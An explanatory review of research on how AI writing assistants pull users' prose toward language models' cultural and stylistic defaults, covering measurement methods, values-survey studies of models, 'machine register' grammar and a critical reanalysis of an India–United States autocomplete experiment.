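# How AI writing assistance pulls users' prose toward a model's cultural and stylistic defaults

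## How writing assistants enter a text, and how a shift in writing is measured

A writing assistant is software that completes, drafts or rewrites a user's text using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Email programs, word processors and web browsers now include such assistants, and chatbots do the same work on request. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about a million messages to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and found that writing was the most common use at work, making up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025.

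A user who asks for an email often specifies no culture, audience or manner. The output still has a greeting, a level of politeness and a choice of examples, which make up the model default. When people keep much of what an assistant supplies, their own prose may shift toward that default. If the default is American, the prose of a writer in India or Japan can shift further than that of a writer in Ohio. The size of the shift depends a good deal on how the model's words get into the text, and the size of the reported effect depends on what researchers measure.

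### History: predictive text before the chatbots

Older phones used word frequencies to guess words from key presses, and smartphone keyboards later suggested the next word. Designers mostly wanted to save keystrokes, but Arnold and colleagues found that suggestions had side effects. People took single words as predictions of what they were already typing, but took whole phrases as ideas for what to say. According to *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022), their work also showed that typing with suggestions made texts shorter and more predictable. The literature review in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) adds that writers used more standard phrases with suggestions, and that the sentiment of the suggestions may carry over into the text.

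Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, compared native and non-native writers of English. They tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a large archive of business emails and had 156 people write four short emails each, with zero, one, three or six suggested phrases in a pop-up list. The emails averaged about 46 words, of which 21.44 were suggested words for non-native writers and 14.49 for native writers. Language background alone did not predict the acceptance rate, but offering three or six phrases instead of one raised it more among non-native writers. Suggestions also changed which phrases people used in birthday emails. Fragments of "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common with suggestions as without, while phrases containing "lovely" were 14 times as common without them. The study grouped people by English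 proficiency and not by culture, so it put non-native writers from different cultures, such as Polish and Portuguese writers, in the same group.

### Inline suggestions, full drafts and rewriting

An inline suggestion is a few words that appear at the cursor while the user types. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave a typical version to writers in India and the United States. When a writer paused for a tenth of a second, the software requested up to ten words from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and showed them in grey after the writer's text. Writers pressed Tab to accept the suggestion, and pressed Escape or kept typing to dismiss it. They accepted only about 12% of suggestions, but the share of the final text that came from the assistant, which researchers call AI reliance, averaged 0.42 for the Americans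 and 0.53 for the Indians. The share could be this high because the essays were short. The required minimum was 50 words, and writers accepted an average of between five and six suggestions per essay.

A user who gets a full draft starts from a complete text and edits it. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese and American employees a "Generate Draft" button. Participants could edit the result freely, or ignore it and write their own email. AI reliance averaged above 0.85 in every group and condition, but that figure covers only the 175 of 228 participants who chose to generate a draft both times they had the option.

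At work, people may keep an AI draft almost whole or discard it, and an average can hide this split. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) examined 108 tickets in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate possible intrusions and an AI tool drafted their closing reports. The median reuse score was 96.7%. Analysts kept at least 95% of the draft in 59 tickets and less than 75% in 28, so they mostly either pasted the draft or started again. The scores can also mislead, since a report rewritten from scratch still scored about 50%, presumably because any two accounts of one incident share many words. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) found a similar spread among freelance writers' 36 submissions: 58% had minor edits or none, 16% had moderate edits and 25% had major rewrites.

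*Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) includes a counterexample, a form with technical and pricing questions. In that document, 20.5% of the human's answer text matched the machine's draft, but only 7.9% of the draft survived. The percentages differ because the draft was evidently much longer than the final answers. AI reliance is measured as a share of the final text, so a user who cuts a long draft down to two of its sentences and sends only those scores 1.0.

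Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit model-written drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until they sounded like their own writing. Editing moved the drafts toward each person's style, but the results stayed closer to model text than to that person's unaided writing, and they varied less between people. Participants still judged the edited texts to be just as representative of themselves as their unaided writing. The comparison may understate how well they recovered their own style, because the unaided samples came from different writing tasks.

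Rewriting starts from a text the user has already finished. It may be the most frequent of the three modes. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two-thirds of writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify the user's text, a category that also includes critique and translation. The user gets back a replacement version and can take it whole, copy parts of it or keep the original. AI reliance is a poor measure for this mode because words that appear in both versions came from the user, so researchers compare the versions instead. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays written before ChatGPT. The models shifted the meaning more, and more uniformly, than the students' own revisions did, even when told to correct only the grammar. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found the same normalising tendency in personal narratives,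 whether the prompt asked the model to "improve" the text or merely to "rewrite" it. Asking for light edits therefore offers little protection. The evidence on meaning is mixed, however. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 880,000 texts in which styles grew more alike but the overall meaning was preserved.

Outside experiments, people mix these modes. When Abdulhai and colleagues let 55 people use a chatbot as they liked for an essay, some asked for ideas or criticism, some had the model continue an opening they had written, and some requested the whole essay. Another 12 refused to let it generate their essay at all.

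### Drift and convergence

Drift is the change in a group's average writing from its baseline, which is how the group writes for the same task without AI. Convergence is a decrease in the differences between writers or groups. The two often occur together and are easy to confuse.

Suppose group A uses 2 stock phrases per 100 words and group B uses 4. Both then start writing with an assistant, and there are two possible outcomes:

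| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no AI | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Both take on the model's phrasing | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Only A changes, toward B's norm | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

The gap shrinks by the same amount in both outcomes. But when both groups take on the model's phrasing, A ends 5 points from B's old norm and B ends 7.5 points from A's, though each began 2 points away. The groups have become more alike, but neither now writes like the other's unaided members. Both write in a machine register, a style typical of language models that matches no human group's natural writing. Only the outcome in the last row would support saying that A now writes more like B. Drift can also happen without convergence. If both groups gained 3 stock phrases, the gap would still be 2.

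Showing Westernisation therefore requires baselines for both groups and a test of direction, not just a smaller gap between the groups.

### The measures

The simplest measure is AI reliance, the share of a text that came from the assistant. A 40-word email that contains 10 words from the assistant scores 0.25. Agarwal and colleagues counted characters, and when a writer edited an accepted suggestion, they counted only the part that remained. Sakai and colleagues counted words. Both methods count only copied text, so a writer who reads a suggestion about pizza, dismisses it and then writes about pizza in her own words scores zero.

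Embedding similarity is meant to capture resemblance beyond shared words. A model turns each text into a list of numbers (3,072 per essay in the India–United States experiment), and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and score 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0. General-purpose embeddings reflect both subject and style, so two essays on sushi can score high even if their styles differ greatly. Baumler and colleagues therefore used a style embedding, trained to place texts by the same author close together even when the content varies. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so a rise in the score between Indian and American essays does not show whether the Indian essays, the American essays or both changed.

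The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words among five, so its ratio is 0.8. "The dog saw the cat and the cat saw the dog" has five different words among eleven, so its ratio is about 0.45. Longer texts nearly always score lower because common words recur, so the ratio is fair only for comparing texts of similar length. The essays that Agarwal and colleagues compared were similar in length.

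Another approach is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to guess which group a writer belongs to, and then test it on essays it has not seen. If it places 90 of 100 unaided essays correctly but only 80 of 100 essays written with AI, the groups have become harder to tell apart. This again measures convergence, since accuracy would fall whether Indians began to write like Americans or both groups began to write like a chatbot.

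Cohen's d measures the size of a difference by dividing the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a single case from its group's average. If one group's emails average 60 words and another's 65, with a standard deviation of 10 words in each, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. These labels mislead when the cases are themselves averages, because averages vary less than single cases. In this example, averages of 25 emails would have a standard deviation of about 2 words, so the same five-word gap would give a d of 2.5. Interpreting a large d therefore requires knowing whether the researchers compared single texts or averages.

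### Turning culture into a variable

Using these measures to compare cultures requires first deciding which writers belong to which culture. Agarwal and colleagues grouped writers by country, keeping only people who had been born in India or the United States and had lived there all their lives. They then checked the groups with a short form of the Schwartz Value Survey, a questionnaire on ten values such as power, tradition and hedonism. The Indian and American averages differed significantly on eight of the ten, all except benevolence and self-direction. This supports the claim that the samples were culturally distinct on average, but it doesn't establish that any single writer was typical of their group, or which of those values come through in a paragraph on food.

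The writing tasks were based on the "cultural onion" of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who pictured culture as layers around a core. The outermost layer is symbols, which are words and objects with a shared meaning, such as food and clothes. Next come heroes, the people a culture admires, and then rituals, its collective activities, such as festivals. Values lie at the core and are so ingrained that members may be unaware of them. The prompts for these layers were, in order, a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. The email is the only task aimed at values, so any finding about values depends on it, but a request for leave also reflects office convention.

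Sakai and colleagues instead used the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall's distinction between low-context communication, which puts the meaning into the words, and high-context communication, which leaves much of it to shared understanding and tends to be indirect and deferential. The United States is the usual example of a low-context culture and Japan of a high-context one. The researchers counted markers such as apologies and phrases like "would it be possible to" per 100 words, so an 80-word email with 4 markers scores 5. They combined indirectness and the softening of demands into one score because the two were hard to separate in practice. A blunt request with apologies added can therefore score as high as a request that is only hinted at.

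Using country as a proxy for culture makes such experiments feasible but leaves out a lot. The 60 Indian participants in the autocomplete study reported 18 languages. All came through Prolific, an English-language recruitment platform, and 85% had a university degree. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that such people know American culture better than the average Indian does. The lifelong residence requirement also excluded migrants, for whom the question of whose norms to follow in an email is probably most pressing. Country is also tied to language. English was a second language for most of the Indians and presumably the first language of most of the Americans, so a difference between the groups may partly reflect the difference in proficiency that Buschek and colleagues had studied. Sakai and colleagues avoided this problem by letting everyone write in their native language, but they then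 had to translate the Japanese emails into English before scoring them. In both experiments, "Western" means US residents who take online studies. Movement toward their prose is therefore evidence about American norms, and French or German writers might not recognise the result as theirs.

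## What language models write when nobody sets a culture or a style

To show that users drift toward a model's default, researchers need to measure that default. Some compare a model's answers with the values and customs of particular countries, and others count the words and grammatical constructions in its prose. On questions of values, the models tested so far answer much like people in certain Western countries, but the models' grammar doesn't match that of any human group.

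### National values

The World Values Survey and the European Values Study collect answers to the same questions from representative samples in more than a hundred countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of these questions to derive two scales, which place each country on a map. One scale runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family and authority, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include environmental protection and tolerance of foreigners.

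In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) put the ten questions to OpenAI models, and by 2024 they had covered five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The prompt named no country and asked the models to answer as "an average human being" or a near-synonym such as "world citizen". They then measured the straight-line distance on the map from each model to each of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 3.95 from Ghana and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned toward self-expression values, but they varied on the other scale, with no trend over time.

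The study lists the three countries nearest to each of the four later models, and the United States is never among them. They are mostly Nordic countries, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand. A default close to Finland is Western but not American, and an experiment that compares only Indians with Americans could not distinguish it from an American default.

Next, Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as a person born and living in a particular country. With GPT-4o, the average distance to that country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and for Jordan it fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the instruction helped for only 71% of countries. The distance to Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94, and the distance to Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. The Finnish result is odd because GPT-4o had answered almost exactly like the average Finn without the instruction. Perhaps naming a country brings out a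 stereotype of it, but Tao and colleagues did not test this.

Answering a questionnaire also differs from writing an essay or an email, and the researchers warn that a model's survey answers may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use. For example, a question about respect for authority would not reveal that GPT-4o tends to suggest Christmas to someone writing about a favourite festival.

### Models built for India

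Several countries now have their own language models, which developers promote as culturally aware. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested six models built for Indian users against six global ones, including GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. The other eleven models had between 7 and 24 billion parameters (numbers set during training), which is small by the standards of commercial assistants.

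When the prompt named no country, every Indian model was further from India on the values map than the United States is. Sarvam-M, the most capable of the six, got closer than that under some prompts. However, its developers made it by fine-tuning a French model, Mistral 3.1 (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts), and Mistral 3.1 itself was even closer to India.

For opinions, the team used 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans differ. They scored the similarity of two sets of answers, Sim, from 0 to 1, as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A model's tilt on a question is then:

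tilt = [Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] ÷ [1 − Sim(India, US)]

The denominator is the distance between the two countries, so the score runs from −1 (as American as possible) to +1 (as Indian as possible). If a model's similarity is 0.5 to India and 0.6 to the United States, and the countries' similarity to each other is 0.5, its tilt is −0.1 ÷ 0.5 = −0.2. Sarvam-M averaged about −0.22. Under the default prompt, no model had a statistically significant tilt toward India.

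A score of 0 can mean that a model is halfway between the two countries or equally unlike both, and several Indian models had raw scores around 0. A model can also score as "American" without answering as Americans do. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians said it would be very bad. Sarvam-M gave that answer 98% of the time, which is closer to the American share but much more uniform than either population's answers.

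Values may be harder to train into a model than facts, so the team also tested knowledge of customs, with 46 multiple-choice questions about India and 20 about the United States. All the models did better on the American questions. That gap alone proves little, since the American questions may simply have been easier. A fairer test compares each Indian model with the global model its developers started from, on the same questions:

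| Original model → Indian version | Correct on India | Correct on US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta improved on Indian questions, by about three points. The results were worse on NormAd, a set of short scenarios that ask whether someone's behaviour is socially acceptable. In one, a guest in India passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral answered correctly and Sarvam-M did not. When the scenario named the country but did not explain the norm, Sarvam-M got 35% of the Indian cases right, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, while Mistral got 61%. There were only 29 Indian scenarios, so each one counts for over three percentage points,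 but one or two awkward items are unlikely to explain a drop of 26 points.

The team also tried Sarvam-M as a writing assistant with 115 Indian participants, using the short-essay tasks from the India–United States autocomplete study. For foods and public figures, 92% of its first suggestions were not Indian. It usually suggested Diwali as a festival, but it also suggested a barbecue to someone writing about Indian Independence Day. Essays written with Sarvam-M had an average embedding similarity to unaided Indian essays of 0.575, against 0.559 for essays written with GPT-4o, a statistically significant but small difference (d = 0.28). The unaided and GPT-4o groups, with 24 and 36 participants, are the same sizes as in the earlier study, so their essays may have been reused from it rather than newly collected.

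The two studies found different effects from prompting. Telling a model to answer as an average Indian moved the global models about 20% closer to India on the map, but the Indian models only 6%. On the Pew questions, the same instruction changed the Indian models' average tilt by just 0.02. Part of the difference may be that the gains Tao and colleagues reported came from larger models and were averaged over many countries. The title of *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) suggests another explanation, that a model can recognize the user's culture without using it in the response. Neither values study covers the flagship models of 2026. The newest OpenAI model in both is GPT-4o, from May 2024.

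### The grammar and vocabulary of model prose

A fair comparison of style requires human and model texts of the same kind on the same subject. Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models 500-word passages by human writers and had each model write the next 500 words. They then counted 66 features from a list by Douglas Biber, a linguist who studies how grammar varies between kinds of text.

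*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises findings that models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses, as in "she left the room, slamming the door", at two to five times the human rate. They used nominalisations, which turn a verb or adjective into a noun ("the implementation of the plan"), at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. The paper also reports that GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. But Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used another formal construction, the agentless passive ("the window was broken"), about half as often as humans.

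Human writers also use nominalisations heavily in some settings, such as research articles, but use few in others, such as film scripts. Linguists call a style that suits a particular setting a register. According to Reinhart's research notes, *LLM style*, GPT-4o and Llama 3 produced dense, rather academic prose even when the opening came from fiction or a television script. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human or Is It AI*, he says that models "write a certain way" and do not necessarily adapt it. "Machine register" is therefore a reasonable name. Each feature exists in human English, but no human group uses that mixture in every setting.

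Later work mostly supports the finding. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared models with people in conversation, creative writing, how-to guides, news and academic prose. The models used more participial clauses and nominalisations than people in every case except creative writing by Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. All the models also used longer words. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found a similar noun-heavy style in ChatGPT, and changing the prompt reduced it only marginally. The pattern also appears in users' own work. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, essays written with a model had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays written without one.

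The evidence on word choice seems at first to conflict. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models used a smaller vocabulary than people and repeated phrases more. "One of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the model texts and 870 times in the human ones, though these raw counts are comparable only if the two collections are of similar size. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), which covers recent GPT and Claude models, found that most of them overused rare word sequences. It also found too many inanimate subjects, as in "the report argues". It compared each model text with a version machine-translated into Japanese and back, which keeps the content but changes the wording. Machine translation introduces patterns of its own, so the paper's comparison with human text is stronger evidence, and it showed the same two excesses.

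Both findings can be true, because a model may repeat a fairly small set of phrases, some of which people rarely use. The results could also depend on which models were tested, since the Llama models in the second study behaved differently from the newest ones.

There is much less evidence that models default to Standard American English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) argues that model development is structurally biased toward American English at several stages. The grammatical profiles can't confirm this, because participial clauses and nominalisations occur in every standard variety of English. A proper test would look at features that differ between varieties, such as "color" and "colour" or "gotten" and "got", in replies to prompts that don't favour any variety.

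### How a default can arise

The first stage of training, next-word prediction, can already produce a default. If most passages about festivals in the training text are about Christmas, "Christmas" becomes the most likely continuation whenever a prompt doesn't specify a festival. The way software picks words can strengthen this default. The software raises the model's probability for each word to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, rescales the results to add up to 1, and then draws a word at random according to these new probabilities. Suppose three festivals have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At T = 0.3, which Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues used in their tests, these become about 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04.

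This mechanism follows from how the models work, but the idea that it explains the Western tilt in values is still a hypothesis. Tao and colleagues list skewed training text as one possible cause, alongside the English wording of their prompts and the values of American developers. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues found that almost all the Indian models had learned to follow instructions from examples that were either translated from English or few in number. They suggest that so little material can't outweigh the Western web text from the first stage of training. The weak results of fine-tuning fit this explanation. Krutrim-2 complicates it, because an Indian company seems to have trained that model from scratch and it still leaned American. Settling the question would require training models that differ only in the cultural mix of their training text, which neither team did.

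The second stage uses human judgements. In the method OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then rank several of its outputs, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds they ranked highly. Something in the training after next-word prediction clearly affects style. The published version of *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) reports that the prose of instruction-tuned models differs more from human prose than that of base models, which have only learned to predict text.

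Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to link this change to the human ratings. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before this later training and one from after it, and had each version continue the text. "Underscore" as a verb rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The increase for "nuanced", over 8,000%, starts from only one or two occurrences in 2.3 million words. The general pattern is firmer. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one did, and 813 of them were also significantly more common in its text than in the human-written abstracts.

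The two versions differ in more than human ratings, so Juzek and Ward also ran an experiment. They prepared 30 pairs of abstracts matched in content and length. One abstract in each pair had many of the overused words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of the overused words.

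This is weak evidence for the causal claim. The main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis accounts for repeated choices, but it tests whether the average differs from zero when it should test against 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the preference only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, short of the usual threshold for significance. In pairs that included "nuanced", participants chose the version with more of the overused words only 46.6% of the time. A very small preference could still matter if training amplifies it, but the experiment did not train a model on the ratings.

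It is also unclear whose taste the ratings would pass on. Some commentators have suggested that "delve" and similar words are more common in the English of African raters, though Juzek and Ward note that follow-up work has not confirmed this. Raters might also be younger than most readers, or might treat certain words as a sign of quality when they skim an unfamiliar text. If the dialect explanation were right, some of the vocabulary that now seems typical of American software would have come from the English spoken in cities such as Nairobi or Lagos.

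The last influence is the system prompt, the instructions that a product's maker places before the user's text and usually keeps hidden. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues came closest to testing this. For one group of participants, they added a system prompt telling Sarvam-M that it was assisting an Indian user. All of its first suggestions then named Indian foods, festivals and people, but the descriptions stayed generic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". The finished essays were no closer to unaided Indian writing than those from the group without the system prompt.

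So a hidden instruction can change what a model mentions but may barely change how the model describes it. The idea that commercial products contain instructions that push users toward American content is conjecture. A Western default can appear without such instructions, since the researchers wrote their own prompts for the values tests and still found one.

### Similar answers from different companies

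If every company's model had the same default, a reader could tell from drift in a user's writing that an assistant was involved, but not which one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how alike the models are. They collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots, such as asking for a metaphor about time. The main analysis covers 25 models.

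A single model's answers to the same request were repetitive, with an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The average was 0.81 between GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which both described a line of phone cases with the words "sleek, without compromising". At least for English requests, a model's country of origin did not guarantee a different answer. The study does not establish the cause but lists shared training data and the training of one model on another's output as possible causes.

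Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. The original paper compared it with answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that. Using the original team's data, the critics looked instead at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above roughly 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains even with the critics' comparison.

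The critics also had another model label the metaphors in each answer. A river appeared in 90% of the original team's answers about time, while weaving, which the original paper named as the second main theme, appeared in 3%. Such heavy reliance on one image suggests a common default, but the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team has answers from people for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

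Models that produce similar ideas can still word them differently. A linguist writing in Scientific American found that ChatGPT and Gemini each have an idiolect, the kind of personal habits that distinguish one human writer from another. A classifier using Reinhart and colleagues' grammatical features identified a text's source, out of six models and a human, 66% of the time, when guessing would give about 14%. Jiang and colleagues' figures are also consistent with differences between models. Among the 50 most similar answers to a request, they found about eight different models on average. Complete separation would give one, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that complete mixing would give about 22.

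An essay that uses a stock metaphor or mentions a globally popular food could therefore reflect the influence of almost any assistant. Finer habits of grammar and wording might help identify which one, but the classifier had around 500 words of pure model output, far more than it would get from a 50-word essay in which half the words are the user's own.

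## The India–United States autocomplete experiment: how people used the suggestions and what they wrote about

Agarwal and colleagues tested how much of a model's defaults users let into their own writing. They had 118 people, 60 in India and 58 in the United States, each write three short essays and an email in English. Some had inline suggestions from GPT-4o, and the others wrote without them. Indians and Americans both wrote faster with suggestions, and the Indians took more of their text from the assistant than the Americans did. The evidence that suggestions changed what the Indians chose to write about is weak, and one of the reported figures appears to be a counting error. There are clearer signs that the suggestions changed how they described the things they chose.

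### Groups, tasks and prompt

Participants were randomly assigned to write with or without suggestions. In India, 36 people had suggestions and 24 did not, while the Americans split evenly, with 29 in each group. The people without suggestions are the baseline for each country. The paper does not explain the uneven split in India, but assigning each of 60 people by coin toss would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

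Prolific has few Indian members, so the team opened the study in India first, waited for recruitment to level off, and then recruited about as many Americans. The two samples differed in more than culture; for example, 72% of the Indians were men, compared with 48% of the Americans. This complicates comparisons between the countries, but not between Indians with and without suggestions, because random assignment tends to even out such differences.

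Participants completed the tasks based on Hofstede's layers of culture: essays on a food, a public figure and a festival, and the leave email. Halfway through, an extra prompt checked that they were reading by telling them to leave the box blank, and everyone passed. The software blocked pasting, which made it harder to bring in text from a chatbot.

The instructions to GPT-4o included the essay topic but not the writer's country, the intended reader or a style, so the suggestions reflect the model's defaults. After accepting a suggestion, participants had to type at least one character before they could see another, so they could not build an essay by pressing Tab repeatedly.

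Before the experiment, the team considered telling the model to favour American content. They compared its suggestions with and without the line "Give American suggestions". In both cases, they noticed that the model defaulted to Western suggestions when the text had no cultural cues and switched to Indian ones once the text supplied an Indian context. They therefore left the line out, reasoning that real users would not write such an instruction. They report no counts from this pilot, so it can't show that the two prompts were equivalent.

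The switch to Indian suggestions still affects how to read the results. Someone who has typed "My favorite festival is" may see Christmas suggested, but someone who has typed "My favorite festival is Diwali" will see suggestions about Diwali. Any influence on the choice of topic therefore comes mostly in the first few words of an essay. After that, the assistant can only influence what the writer says about the topic.

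### How often people accepted suggestions

The 65 people with suggestions were shown 12,015 and accepted 1,476, or 12.3%. They pressed Escape for only 0.6% of the suggestions they rejected, and otherwise kept typing. Of the rejected suggestions, 68.8% were on the screen for less than half a second, which is hardly long enough to read ten words in the middle of a sentence. The low acceptance rate therefore doesn't mean that people considered and disliked the rest. Without these brief rejections, the rate is about 31%.

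Participants also accepted a larger share of suggestions as their essays went on, from 9.2% in the first third of a task to 12.1% in the second and 15.9% in the last. Agarwal and colleagues propose that the suggestions became more useful with more context. Participants may also have grown impatient, since they were paid a flat $2 however long they took and could not move on until they had written 50 words.

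On average, Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions in a task and American participants 19%. Both figures are well above the overall acceptance rate of 12.3% because they give each essay equal weight. If one writer accepts 4 of 10 suggestions and another accepts 4 of 90, the average of their rates is 22%, but together they accepted only 8% of the suggestions they saw. Essays in which people typed past dozens of suggestions lower the overall rate in the same way.

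The Indian participants also relied more on the AI, with a reliance score of 0.53 against 0.42 for the Americans. If one essay were picked at random from each country, the Indian essay would contain the larger share of assistant text about 64% of the time. The difference is likely to be real, but the reported p-value, below 0.001, overstates the evidence for it, because the test treats 260 essays as independent when 65 people wrote four each. If each person counted as one case and the groups overlapped to the same degree, the p-value would be about 0.06. The true figure is probably between the two, since one person's essays are similar in this respect but not identical.

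Indian participants may have relied more on the suggestions for several reasons. Buschek and colleagues had already found that non-native English writers accepted more suggestions when shown a list of several phrases. Agarwal and colleagues cite surveys in which people outside the West trusted AI more than Americans did. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Whatever the reason, the higher reliance gave the model's defaults more opportunity to appear in the Indian essays.

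### Did the Americans benefit more?

The abstract of the paper reports greater efficiency gains for Americans. A press account, Neuroscience News' *AI Writing Tools May Erase Cultural Nuances*, likewise tells readers that Indians got a smaller productivity boost because they often had to correct the suggestions. The times point, if anything, the other way:

| Average time per task | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Time saved |
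|---|---|---|---|
| Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 99 seconds (35%) |
| Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds | 71 seconds (30%) |

The Indians saved 28 seconds more per task than the Americans, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 85 seconds more saved by the Indians to 30 seconds more saved by the Americans. Writing speed in words per second rose significantly in both countries, and somewhat more for the Indians.

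The American advantage appears only when Agarwal and colleagues divide each participant's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. They reasoned that Indian participants had needed more suggestions to reach a similar speed. Because each extra suggestion might help less than the one before, they compared only essays with at most seven accepted suggestions. In those essays, the Americans' speed per accepted suggestion was significantly higher.

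But this measure attributes all of a person's speed to the suggestions, including the speed they would have had without help. Suppose two people both write 0.20 words per second unaided. One accepts three suggestions and speeds up to 0.26, and the other accepts six and speeds up to 0.32. Each suggestion added 0.02 words per second for both of them, yet the paper's measure is 0.087 for the first person and 0.053 for the second. People who accept fewer suggestions or type faster unaided tend to score higher. The Americans did both, so they could have scored higher even if each suggestion had helped the two groups equally. A fairer version would subtract each country's unaided speed before dividing.

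The claim that Indians had to correct the suggestions more often has a separate problem. The team counted an accepted suggestion as modified if it no longer appeared word for word in the finished essay, so suggestions that the writer later deleted also counted. Indians modified at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%, a difference the paper calls highly significant, with a large effect (d = 0.91).

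That result comes from a misuse of the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by sampling repeatedly from the same data. The researchers drew a random sample equal in size to 80% of the tasks, allowing repeats, and calculated the percentage of sampled tasks in each country that had a modified suggestion. They did this 100 times and then ran a t-test on the two sets of 100 percentages, as if each percentage were a new observation. But researchers can choose any number of samples, and taking more adds no information about the participants. With 10,000 samples instead of 100, the t-statistic would have been about ten times as large.

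The draws show how uncertain each percentage is. Their standard deviations were 4.2 points for the Indians and 4.8 for the Americans, which makes the uncertainty of the gap about 6.4 points. The gap is only 4.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Comparing the 144 Indian tasks directly with the 116 American ones leads to the same conclusion.

Even a real gap would be hard to interpret, because people who accept more suggestions have more chances to modify one. If everyone modified 15% of the suggestions they accepted, someone who accepted five per task would modify at least one in 56% of tasks, and someone who accepted six would do so in 62%. That gap is larger than the one in the study, even though the suggestions suited both writers equally well.

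### The choice of foods, festivals and public figures

The first food GPT-4o suggested to the Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first public figures it suggested were Western, with one exception. Its suggestions often stayed foreign even after the writer started typing a name. In one case, it suggested Dr. Martin Luther King, then Dr. Anthony Fauci, and then Dr. A.P.J. Abdul Kalam, a scientist and former president of India.

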